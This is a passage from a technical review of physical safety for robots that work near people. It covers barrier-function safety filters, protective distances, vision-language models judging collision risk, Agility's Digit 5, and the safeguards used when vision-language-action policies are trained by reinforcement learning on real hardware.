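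Parma and colleagues put this constraint into two controllers. Method I corrects the arm's motion as little as possible but doesn't limit how far the arm can move from its path. It completed 994 laps in simulation, but reached only 63 percent of the points it was supposed to pass through, and the arm's detours took it into the operator's workspace. Method II can also slow the arm along its path, and it limits how far each joint can deviate, which keeps the arm near that path. It completed 789 laps and reached 93 percent of the points.

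The paper's main result is that Method II had a 63 percent lower trajectory error than Method I, with a mean of 1.4 centimetres compared with 3.8. The industrial controller is left out of this comparison because it never leaves the path. On a real UR10e arm, Method II's error was about half of Method I's, at 1.1 centimetres compared with 2.3. The lap counts are better evidence for Method II because they compare it with current practice, but they come from simulation and from recordings of people who could not react to the robot.

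In a real test with live tracking, h sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving toward the person, when the person approached quickly and the arm could not reverse in time. Parma and colleagues write that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but such a guarantee holds only if the person moves roughly as predicted and the arm can brake hard enough. They suggest a larger C to fix this, which would sacrifice some of the speed gained by using prediction.

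### Zones from data on where people stand

Bajrami and colleagues study what size of protective field suits a particular workplace, without changing the safety system. They mounted a camera at each of the two cells and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Operators spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the workpiece. People who had no task at the robot also crossed the field, which stopped the robot.

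A bigger field lets the robot move faster, but more passers-by enter it and trigger stops. With a smaller field, the robot must slow down or brake harder. The program lists field sizes that satisfy the distance formula, each with its highest permitted speed. It then replays the recorded movements against each field, counts the stops it would have caused, and picks the field with the least total lost time. In one cell, it recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Given the example arm's braking and reaction time, such a cut would lower the top speed from 1.2 to just under 1.0 metres per second. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells.

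The camera never controls the robot. A safety engineer reviews each recommendation and has to accept the new configuration through the usual process. Every candidate satisfies the formula, so a tracking error can lead to a poor choice of field but doesn't leave anyone less protected. This is an attractive way to use learned perception near people, but it might suit a robot with a VLA less well, since a new instruction can change where people stand and a recommendation based on last month's traffic may no longer help.

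Even with this cautious approach, the researchers found no test customers beyond the first two, partly because of data protection concerns and partly because any change to an approved cell requires a new risk assessment. They cite a survey of German system integrators, the firms that install robots, in which 75 percent said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can do. Only 32 percent thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running.

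### Can a vision-language model judge the distance?

A laser scanner cannot distinguish a person who is about to reach for a part from one who is walking past. A vision-language model might, and it could also detect collisions without special sensors. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, May 2026) tested such models on 2,940 simulated episodes in which a four-legged Spot robot with an arm shares a home with a walking person. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers do not depend on human judgment.

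The models received three moments from each episode and had two tasks, each with 450 clips. The first was to classify whether the robot was moving safely, touching the furniture or walls, or touching the person. The second was to predict whether either kind of collision was about to happen, at most about a second ahead. Some of the safe clips were near misses, in which the person was less than 1.5 metres away but no collision followed.

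The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which averages over the three answers and falls with both missed cases and false positives. GPT-5.5 did best on the current state, scoring 56.2 with four camera views. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on early warning, scoring 51.2 with two views and distances shown as colours. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind trained for physical reasoning in robotics, did not beat either of them. One human expert scored 74.1 and 75.3 on the two tasks with four views but only 58.3 and 59.9 with two, so part of the difficulty is that a few still pictures show too little.

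The models often raised false alarms. With four views, GPT-5.5 predicted a collision in 74 percent of the near misses and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 70 percent, compared with 22 percent for the expert. Gemini Robotics-ER did so in only 34 percent, but was much worse at recognising when the robot was about to hit the person. Giving the models an overhead map of both paths sharply reduced false alarms, but with the map alone they could hardly detect whether the robot was touching anything.

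Contact with furniture and walls was the hardest category, with an average accuracy of about 21 percent. In some clips, a wall filled the arm camera's view and the model still concluded that the robot had not hit anything. When furniture was about to block the robot, the models often named the person as the danger instead.

Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a wheeled robot moving among people, with true distances measured by motion capture. The model was right in 52 percent of 50 clips when asked whether the robot was within a metre of the person wearing the camera, which is no better than chance. Its distance estimates barely tracked the true values (a correlation of 0.24). It put the robot less than 1 metre away in 6 of 20 frames in which the robot was more than 2 metres away. Its final answer matched its distance estimates in 49 of the 50 clips, so it was applying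 the rule correctly to bad estimates. Its accuracy rose to 66 percent when it had to predict an approach from images half a second apart. It seems to judge movement across several images more easily than distance in metres.

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may well score higher. The study also did not test the obvious alternative, which is to calculate distance from depth images and joint angles. Still, better scores would not remove the delay. If a model takes one second to answer, the person and the arm in the earlier example come 2.1 metres closer together in that time. A vision-language model is therefore more useful for slower decisions, such as lowering the speed limit when a child enters the room, while a faster sensor still triggers the stop. If the model's output can only make the robot more cautious, a mistake wastes time but does not reduce the protective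 distance.

### A humanoid without a fence

Agility Robotics, an American company whose Digit humanoids carry bins in warehouses and factories, claims that its new Digit 5 can work without the physical barriers earlier Digits needed. It announced the robot in September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI software to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. The company says a software-based safety control governs the response in real time.

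A humanoid maker interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* explains "cooperative safety" in similar terms. The robot must first tell a person in the aisle from a pillar, then switch off parts of itself so that it cannot cause harm. The interviewee says this is a hard problem and that the company has solved it. NVIDIA states that Agility is building its IGX Thor computer and Halos Core safety technology into Digit's system for detecting people. This suggests that detection has its own safety-related hardware and software, as the distance calculations above would require. Both companies making these statements have a commercial interest in them.

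Digit 5's weight is a good reason for it to avoid all contact with people. 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) reports that the robot weighs 129 kilograms and can carry another 22.7. With the whole machine moving, the spring model used for ISO's contact limits would allow it to hit a person's chest at only about 0.3 metres per second, far below walking pace. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable than comparable wheeled robots and pose a bigger risk near people.

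Its report gives no detection range, reaction time or stopping distance. The stopping distance could be large, because a legged robot cannot simply freeze and sitting down takes time. Suppose one walks at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.15 seconds and needs a full second to come to rest. With a person walking toward it at 1.6 metres per second and the same 0.25-metre reserve, the protective distance is 2.7 metres. That distance is easy to maintain in an open hall, but at the end of a warehouse aisle the robot's own cameras may not detect a person until the person is much closer.

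Sensors elsewhere in the building could detect people round the corner. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics, which supplies safety equipment external to the robot, including a handheld stop control for a supervisor and systems that alert the robot to people its own sensors can't detect. Their signals would have to reach the robot within the reaction time that the formula allows, since every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the required distance. Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027.

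## What makes learning on a physical robot dangerous?

Engineers can run a finished policy a few hundred times and estimate how often it fails. During reinforcement learning, the policy may be different by the next attempt, so most evidence about the robot's behaviour goes out of date. A force limit or protective distance that the robot's own safety functions enforce still holds after the policy changes.

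The robot also has to try untested actions. It can only find a better way to insert a plug, for example, by moving differently from before, so learning algorithms add random variation to its actions. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents software for training robots in the real world, states that the motor controller has to be safe enough for a policy that explores with random actions. The manual for UniROS, another robot-learning package, warns on its *Known limitations* page of "random-ish actions early on" and leaves users to set bounds on them.

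A robot that learns on physical hardware learns partly from its failures, such as finding out that a certain grip spills coffee by spilling it. Rare accidents may never happen during training. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt has a 33 percent chance of happening at least once in 400 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 1,000. Developers therefore can't rely on practice to remove rare accidents, and they wouldn't want the robot to learn by injuring people.

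Each attempt wears the hardware and usually ends with a reset, in which the robot or a person puts everything back. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes two hours of training on plugging in an Ethernet cable that produced only 15 minutes of robot data, because resets and other overhead took the rest. Some resets bring a person within the arm's reach. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained two arms to fit a timing belt over pulleys, with a person resetting the task. The training data contained 108,000 steps in attempts of at most 200 steps, so a person reset the belt at least about 540 times.

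*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (October 2025), a review, found that researchers had mostly tested reinforcement learning of VLAs in simulation, because it takes many attempts and risks unsafe behaviour on real robots. But a month later, Physical Intelligence published results from real robots that made espresso, folded laundry in a home and assembled boxes in a factory. Some groups still avoid the risk of unsafe behaviour by training inside a learned simulator, as in *SafeDojo* (2026).

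### How Recap trains π*0.6

The company's method, Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*), starts with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task. It then applies three steps, which developers can repeat.

1. **Data collection.** The robot attempts the task several hundred times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. For espresso making, the team collected 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections.
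2. **Value function.** A second, smaller network learns to predict how an attempt will turn out. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for the last step of a success, and a large penalty, −C_fail, for the last step of a failure. In a successful attempt, the remaining reward is therefore minus the number of steps left. The network's prediction V(o) rises when the robot makes progress and falls when it makes a mistake.
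3. **Advantage-conditioned training.** The program calculates how much better than expected each action turned out, labels it accordingly, and trains the VLA on all the recorded actions with their labels.

The advantage of the action at time t is

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊₄₉) + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ),

where r is the reward and 50 steps last one second. Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps, and a second later it predicts 330. Then A = −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps further along than expected. If A is above a threshold, the program adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The VLA learns to imitate good and bad actions alike, but also learns which label goes with which. In use, it always receives the positive label and so produces the kind of action that earned it. Experts' corrections count as positive automatically.

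The team usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's own data counted as positive. The policy for folding T-shirts and shorts was already reliable but slow, so they raised that task's threshold until only about 10 percent counted. Since the reward counts steps, the higher threshold mainly selects for speed.

The gains mentioned earlier, more than double the throughput and about half the failures, came on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success rates reached at least 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. Amin and colleagues report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, while Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) says it ran from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which would be 18 hours. Either is a long time for a robot to handle hot drinks. In box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round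 of training before doubling after the second, so an updated policy can be worse than the one it replaces.

### What the reward leaves out

Recap's objective has no separate safety penalty. The labels do penalise some accidents, since an espresso attempt counts as a failure if the robot spills the coffee or drops the portafilter (the metal filter holder). But the reward has no term for contact force, speed near a person, or collisions that don't make the task fail.

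The reward also includes a penalty for failure that gains in speed can offset. Suppose this penalty, C_fail, is 10,000 steps, the length of the 200-second time limit for espresso. A shortcut that saves one second is worth 50 steps, so taking it raises the expected reward as long as it adds less than about half a percentage point to the failure rate. The reward does not penalise a shortcut that takes the arm within a centimetre of somebody's wrist but touches nothing.

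The paper describes a robot with three cameras and two six-jointed arms that receive joint positions 50 times a second. It mentions no limits on workspace, speed or force. The arms may well have had such limits, but the paper gives no way to judge how much they helped keep the trials safe.

Recap explores cautiously. Amin and colleagues call its exploration "largely greedy", meaning the robot mostly takes the actions its policy already favours and finds new solutions through the policy's randomness and human corrections. The VLA imitates actions that a robot or a person has already carried out, so each round mainly makes some of those actions more likely and others less likely. The team also restarts from the pretrained model in each round to prevent gradual drift. The policy stays fixed while the robot collects data, so developers can test each new version before its next few hundred attempts.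 One optional setting weakens this caution by exaggerating the difference between the labelled and unlabelled behaviour. At high values it can cause "overly aggressive motions", so the team kept it moderate.

### Keeping a small policy close to a large one

Recap retrains the whole VLA, which takes too long after every attempt. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026) instead freezes the VLA and trains a small network on top of it. The small network receives a compact summary of the VLA's internal state and the action chunk that the VLA proposes, then outputs its own chunk of ten actions, or 0.2 seconds of movement. A person decides when to hand control from the VLA to the small network, so the small network practises only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task.

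A further network, the critic, estimates Q(x, a), the future reward expected after chunk a in state x. Training minimises

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²,

where ã is the VLA's proposal and β sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards it. At the minimum, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives a − ã = ∇Q/(2β), where ∇Q is the slope of Q with respect to the action. The policy therefore moves further from the VLA the more the critic expects to gain by it. Raising β shortens the distance but never sets a maximum, so a badly mistaken critic can still lead the robot far from the VLA's proposal. A small, fixed amount of random noise comes on top.

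In only 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, the method raised success at driving a tiny screw from 20 to 65 percent and made the difficult part of some tasks up to three times as fast. But the small networks train on the robot with hundreds of updates a second, which leaves no natural pause to test a new policy.

### Protection below the policy

HIL-SERL, the 2024 system behind the timing-belt experiment, trains a small policy rather than a VLA. The policy learns from 20 to 30 demonstrations, its own attempts and a person's corrections. It reached 100 percent success on all its tasks, in most cases after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) places HIL-SERL and its predecessor SERL at the start of a line of work that now includes fine-tuning VLAs.

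HIL-SERL's training objective rewards randomness and has no term that keeps the policy close to an earlier one. The main protection is in the low-level controller. For tasks involving contact, this is an impedance controller, the damped spring described earlier, running at 1,000 Hz. The policy sends it a new target ten times a second. If the target is more than a distance Δ from the arm's actual position, the controller moves the target back to within Δ before calculating the force. This limits the spring force to k_p·Δ, where k_p is the stiffness. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a Δ of 1 centimetre, the limit is 10 N. The target 4 centimetres inside an object, which produced 40 N in the earlier example, would produce only 10 N under this limit.

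The full bound in the paper is much looser, because it includes damping:

F ≤ k_p·Δ + 2k_d·Δ·f,

where k_d is the damping and f the control frequency. With a damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre, the second term alone is 1,000 N. It would reach that value only if the error flipped from one extreme to the other within a millisecond. The controller smooths the target, which makes such a jump unlikely, but the force engineers can expect in practice is far below the force the formula rules out.

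Luo and colleagues explain in the SERL paper why they clip the target in the fast loop rather than in the policy's output. Delicate parts may require a Δ of micrometres. A policy limited to 50 micrometres per step, at ten steps a second, would need 200 seconds to cross 10 centimetres. Clipping in the fast loop allows 50 micrometres in each of 100 cycles, or 5 millimetres per policy step, so the same movement takes 2 seconds. The arm can still move fast through empty space, but it presses only lightly once something blocks it. Like a soft arm, clipping in the fast loop helps more against clamping than against a blow.

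In two of the HIL-SERL tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the policy commanded forces directly instead of using this controller, and Luo and colleagues describe no comparable clip for them. Whipping, the most violent motion in the study, had the least protection of any that the paper describes, because nobody gave corrections during the attempts either. The motion made corrections impractical.

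### The ordinary guardrails

The three methods rely on different safeguards, and the papers document them unevenly.

| Guardrail | What it prevents | Recap | RL Token | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Reaching people or objects outside a set area | Not described | None on actions | Implied by Xu and colleagues |
| Speed or step clipping | Sudden large movements | Not described | Not described | Target clipped in the fast loop |
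| Compliant controller | High force while pressing or clamping | Not described | Not described | Yes, except in two fast tasks |
| Staying near known behaviour | Actions unlike any tried before | Imitates recorded actions | Penalty for leaving the VLA's proposal | No such constraint |
| Attended runs | Continuing after a visible mistake | Some attempts | Labels, handovers and optional corrections | Corrections, except in whipping |
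| Resets | Starting from an unplanned position | By people | Method not described | Scripted or by hand |

A bounding box also makes learning easier, because the robot has less space to search. When Xu and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on their own robot, it failed to learn the Ethernet task. They attribute the failure to the higher control rate and the lack of a bounding box on the actions. Hugging Face, whose LeRobot software includes a version of HIL-SERL, lists bounds on the joints and the hand among its safety tools. However, a box doesn't prevent collisions inside it, and a person who resets the task by hand has to reach inside.

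A limit on the size of each step caps a robot's speed only at a given control rate. One centimetre per action is 10 centimetres per second at HIL-SERL's 10 Hz but 50 centimetres per second at RL Token's 50 Hz. Developers who move a policy from a 10 Hz robot to a 50 Hz one and keep the old step limit therefore raise its top speed fivefold.

Developers can also allow only small corrections to a fixed policy. Policy Decorator, which Xu and colleagues discuss, adds a correction, multiplied by a chosen factor, to the frozen VLA's action. If the correction network's output has a maximum, this limits how far the robot can depart from the VLA's action. Policy Decorator's developers have shown it only in simulation, with millions of steps. DSRL, which Xu and colleagues tested on the real robot, lets reinforcement learning choose only the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions, so the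 robot can do only what the VLA might have done anyway. On the Ethernet task, DSRL succeeded about as often as RL Token but gained much less speed. A tighter limit on exploration seems to reduce performance, though a single task is weak evidence.

### Does a pretrained start make exploration safer?

A robot that can already roughly do a task should flail less than one that starts with random movements. HIL-SERL without demonstrations or corrections succeeded in 0 percent of trials on each of the three tasks tested, so a robot learning that way fails throughout training. In a more direct comparison, in RL Token, Xu and colleagues stopped feeding the VLA's proposal to the small network. The robot eventually performed as well on the Ethernet task, but it failed significantly more often during training and occasionally showed degenerate behaviour. Removing the pull towards the proposal hurt performance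 more than any other change.

These were failures to insert a cable. The researchers did not count collisions or measure forces, so the comparison shows that a pretrained start reduces failed attempts, but not whether it reduces dangerous ones. Keeping a policy close to a VLA is safe only if the VLA's own actions are safe. The two models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned collided with an obstacle in all 20 runs on each task, and a penalty for departing from the actions they propose would pull a policy back towards the collision. RL Token also trains almost entirely in the seconds when the robot is in contact with something. Its policy learned to press on the connector and wiggle it, which no demonstration had shown. This is useful for inserting a plug, but it shows that the pull towards the VLA does not prevent a policy from learning new ways to apply force.

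HIL-SERL suggests that the controller may matter at least as much as robot pretraining. Its policies had no such pretraining, yet they learned to insert memory and a solid-state drive into a motherboard, and the computer still started afterwards. Demonstrations and corrections also helped. Pretraining probably reduces wild movements, but the case for relying on it to protect people is weak.

### Do faster policies hit harder?

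All three methods reward speed. HIL-SERL does so through the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.97 and ten steps a second, finishing one second sooner makes the same success worth 36 percent more. HIL-SERL's policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for policies trained by imitation. On the Ethernet task, the median attempt took 228 steps (about 4.6 seconds) with the original VLA, 146 steps (about 2.9 seconds) with a human operator and 66 steps (about 1.3 seconds) with RL Token.

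In the spring model used for the ISO limits, the peak force of a collision is proportional to speed, so a hand moving 3.5 times as fast would hit with 3.5 times the peak force. But an attempt can be shorter without the hand moving faster. The original VLA often approached the port, backed away and tried again, while the trained policy usually inserted the connector in one movement. Some or even most of the time saved may come from avoiding retries.

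None of these papers answers the question, because none reports the speed or peak force at contact before and after training. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer method that its developers compared with HIL-SERL on a real arm, also evaluates learning by success, human intervention and efficiency. The missing measurement should be easy to make, since most HIL-SERL policies already received force and torque readings from the robot's hand.

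Speed makes human correction a weaker safeguard. Amin and colleagues found that as the laundry policy approached an expert's pace, the expert had difficulty correcting it. A speed cap in the low-level controller would still work at that pace, but it might undo some of the time savings from training.

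## Can a safety filter stop a learned policy from colliding?

A speed cap in the controller slows the robot everywhere, even in empty space. A safety filter can instead vary the limit with distance, so the arm moves freely until it nears an obstacle and then slows only its motion toward the obstacle. Most filters built for VLAs do this with a control barrier function, as Parma and colleagues did for an industrial arm. The mathematics is short and works well when the distances are accurate. Existing filters differ mainly in how they obtain those distances and which parts of the robot they protect.

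### The barrier condition

Suppose a gripper is moving straight toward a wine glass at distance d, and the engineers want to keep 5 centimetres clear. They set h = d − 0.05, in metres, so the safe set is every position with h ≥ 0. A rule that only forbade negative h would act at the last moment, when the arm might be too fast to stop. The barrier condition acts earlier, by limiting how fast h may fall:

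dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. The simplest choice is a constant times h. With a constant of 2 per second, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −2h.

When the gripper is 25 centimetres from the glass, h is 0.20, so h may fall by at most 0.4 metres per second, which is also the gripper's top approach speed at that distance. If the VLA commands 0.6, the filter cuts it to 0.4. A command of 0.3 passes unchanged until the gripper is 20 centimetres away.

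The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at 15 centimetres from the glass and 0.02 at 6 centimetres. If the VLA keeps pushing toward the glass, h is 0.2·e^(−2t) metres after t seconds. It falls to 2.7 centimetres after one second and 0.4 after two, but never reaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, as long as h is accurate and the arm moves as commanded.

In three dimensions, the action u is a velocity with a direction, and many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one nearest to the VLA's request by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

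minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to ∇h·u + α(h) ≥ 0

The vector ∇h points in the direction that increases h fastest, here straight away from the glass, and ∇h·u is the resulting dh/dt. If the VLA requests 0.6 metres per second toward the glass and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed toward the glass to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper may slide past. If the request points straight at the glass, the gripper slows almost to a stop in front of it, because the program doesn't search for a way around.

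An obstacle that moves changes h even when the arm is still, which adds a term:

∇h·u + ∂h/∂t + α(h) ≥ 0

Suppose a hand approaches the gripper at 0.8 metres per second, the speed Zhang and colleagues assumed. When the hand is 25 centimetres away, a filter without the extra term would let the gripper approach at up to 0.4 metres per second. The term lowers that limit to −0.4, so the gripper has to back away.

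### AEGIS, step by step

A VLA outputs motions, not distances, so the filter has to get h from somewhere else. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe AEGIS, which they call the first system to combine control barrier functions with a VLA. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
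2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and the program keeps the detection with the highest confidence.
3. Two depth cameras convert the object's pixels into points in space. The program removes background and stray points, including the 20 percent farthest from the centre, and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
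5. The quadratic program corrects each of the VLA's actions, 20 times a second.

To calculate h, the program places an imaginary plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, on the side facing the obstacle. The distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid is h. While h is positive, the plane separates the two shapes, so they cannot touch. The program turns the plane as the arm moves, because a badly angled plane would make h too small and slow the arm needlessly.

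AEGIS uses α(h) = 10h, which is five times as steep as in the wine glass example. A gripper approaching at 0.2 metres per second can therefore keep that speed until h falls to 2 centimetres. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2 percent of each control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they made by adding obstacles to LIBERO tasks. Each of the 16 tasks has one version with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Running each version 50 times gives 1,600 runs. The obstacles do not move unless the robot knocks them.

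When the robot could change the gripper's position but not its angle, π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.7 percent of runs on its own and in 77.9 percent with AEGIS. With rotation allowed, the figures were 17.1 and 68.9 percent. AEGIS also raised task success, from 50.9 to 68.1 percent without rotation and from 57.8 to 67.5 percent with it. One reason is that a knocked-over obstacle can block the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

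These figures count avoidance and success separately, so a run that avoids the obstacle may still fail the task. Two later papers re-ran AEGIS and measured the safe success rate, the share of runs that complete the task without a collision. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.4 percent with AEGIS and 18.3 percent for π0.5 alone. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports 49.75 and 15.06 percent. Both papers changed parts of the set-up, such as the model that names the obstacle, and still got similar results, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. But with AEGIS the robot still completes the task without a collision in only about half of runs, even when nothing else in the scene moves.

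Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception. The model may identify the wrong object, the detector may misplace it, or the program may discard so many depth points that the ellipsoid is too small. Some collisions involve the rest of the arm, because AEGIS constrains only the gripper. The team also ran AEGIS on a real Franka Panda arm, with two tasks and various obstacles, but presented the results as a video without success or collision rates.

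### Keeping up with a moving obstacle

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start of a run, because the models that name and find it are slow. On Agarwal's laptop, similar models needed about 1.1 seconds to name an object and almost half a second to find it. If someone moves the obstacle during the run, the filter keeps the robot away from the obstacle's old position instead of its new one.

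Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, skip the naming step. Their filter treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for, which it identifies from the VLA's internal calculations. VLAs contain many attention heads, components that calculate how heavily each part of the input counts in the next stage of processing. Park and colleagues recorded every head in π0.5 during four runs and found that head 3 in layer 12 gave the most weight to the part of the image showing the object the robot was working toward.

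At run time, the program adds up this head's weight on each object over several recent images, then divides the total by the object's area so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter stops treating it as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. Reading the head takes only 0.8 milliseconds, because the VLA has already done most of the calculation.

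A fast image-segmentation program finds the objects in every cycle, and the filter moves their ellipsoids to match. Tracking and filtering together take 49 of the 50 milliseconds available at 20 Hz.

Park and colleagues added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that slide from one point to another in 1.5 seconds. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, π0.5 collided in 76 percent of runs without a filter. A fixed filter, which kept using the obstacle's starting position, only reduced this to 71 percent. The attention-guided filter reduced it to 27 percent and raised safe success from 21 to 56 percent. With static obstacles, π0.5 collided somewhat more often with the attention-guided filter than with the fixed one (27 percent of runs compared with 21), but the fixed filter had the obstacle's exact outline from the simulator.

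All of this took place in simulation, without people. The filter updates the obstacle's position but leaves its speed out of the barrier condition, so it would let the gripper in the earlier example move toward the oncoming hand. Park and colleagues trained the segmentation program on manipulable objects, so it would probably need further training to find hands.

### Protecting the rest of the arm

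Agarwal extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the same quadratic program. In static scenes, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced the share of runs with collisions from 31 to 25 percent.

The system also tracks the obstacle with optical flow, which follows a small set of pixels from one image to the next. Tracking takes about 3 milliseconds and runs every fifth control cycle. In simulated tests that mostly used moving obstacles, π0.5 collided in 65.6 percent of runs without a filter, 35.7 percent with AEGIS and 27.3 percent with Agarwal's filter. The safe success rate was 50.4 percent with Agarwal's filter and 44.9 percent with AEGIS, but this difference was not statistically significant. The obstacles moved at 5 centimetres per second, one sixteenth of the speed of the hand in the earlier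 example.

Agarwal reports 32 runs on a real SO-101, a small tabletop arm, 16 with the filter and 16 without. In each run, somebody carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. The arm touched the object in 3 of the filtered runs and 11 of the unfiltered runs. A person's hand was close to the robot in these tests, but the filter's ellipsoid was fitted to the object.

Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and anything it is holding, and they avoid ellipsoids, which fit hollow or angular objects badly. Their program divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark which are occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation, ∇²h = f, for h, with h fixed at zero on every obstacle surface and f negative in the free space. In one dimension, between two walls a distance L apart and with f = −2, the solution is h = x(L − x), which is zero at both walls and highest midway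 between them. In three dimensions, the same equation gives a smooth h around obstacles of any shape, without requiring a model to identify them.

The program applies the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm's surface. When the gripper closes on an object, the program adds points around that object. With 1-centimetre cells throughout the workspace, solving the equation takes about 92 milliseconds and the whole calculation takes about 260 milliseconds, which is far too slow. Using 3-centimetre cells, with a finer grid only around the task, cuts the total to 8.5 milliseconds.

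On SafeLIBERO, Wilkinson and colleagues measured 91.2 percent collision avoidance for their method, compared with 73.0 percent for AEGIS and 23.1 percent for π0.5 alone. Without the extra points on the held object, collision avoidance fell to 76.7 percent. Safe success was no better than with AEGIS, at 52.1 percent compared with 54.4 percent. Many runs that would have ended in a collision therefore ended with an unfinished task instead, which is preferable if the obstacle is a person's arm.

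### Correcting a whole chunk

A filter that checks one action at a time does nothing until the next action would break the condition, and may then have to correct that action sharply. But the version of π0.5 in these tests outputs ten actions at once, which cover half a second of movement, so the program could start steering earlier.

π0.5 generates its actions by flow matching. It starts from a chunk of random numbers, and the network calculates how to change them so that they look more like a real motion. The program makes a tenth of that change, queries the network again, and repeats this until it has taken ten steps.

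English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, put the barrier inside this loop. After each step, their program predicts the gripper's next ten positions from the unfinished chunk. It calculates the clearance B at each position, beyond a margin of 1 centimetre, and requires

Bⱼ ≥ (1 − γ)·Bⱼ₋₁

This is the barrier condition for motion in discrete steps. With their γ of 0.9, each clearance must be at least a tenth of the one before. Clearances of 10, 6 and 0.5 centimetres would fail, because 0.5 is less than a tenth of 6. The program then finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that satisfies every condition. The network continues from the corrected version, so it can adapt the rest of the motion to the correction, which is impossible once the chunk is finished.

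In SafeLIBERO, the method from English and colleagues avoided collisions in 82.8 percent of runs, compared with a published 77.9 percent for AEGIS, and completed the task in 81.6 percent, compared with 68.1. The gain was largest on tasks with several stages, where it succeeded in 77 percent of runs and AEGIS in 44. However, the method took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras, so part of the difference may come from better information. The obstacles did not move, and the method protects only the gripper.

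*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* reports hardware results for a similar idea. In more than 150 trials on an SO-101 arm, π0 stayed out of a forbidden region 15 percent of the time without a filter and 68 percent with a filter on its final output. With the barrier inside flow matching, it stayed out every time, and task success was about the same as without a filter. The project page describes the forbidden regions as a sphere and a plane that keeps the arm off the table. The designers set both in advance, so the robot didn't have to detect them. The perfect score is therefore evidence that the control method works when the geometry is known, which is also where AEGIS's theory is strongest.

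*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint during fine-tuning as well. Whenever a flow-matching step would take an action past a limit, the method shortens the step to end exactly at the limit. Training with the same rule teaches the network to turn along the limit instead of pushing against it. When the researchers blocked that training signal, success at placing a shoe fell from 98 to 3 percent, although every action stayed within the limits.

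These limits apply to the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, not its distance from anything. The method kept every step within the limits, and π0.5 completed 81.5 percent of simulated tasks, compared with 75.3 percent without the safeguard. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary π0.5 on demonstrations that never exceeded the limits, but it stayed within them on only 48 percent of steps. Training a VLA on demonstrations that respect a limit therefore doesn't ensure that it will respect that limit. The hardware test had only five runs on each of two tasks.

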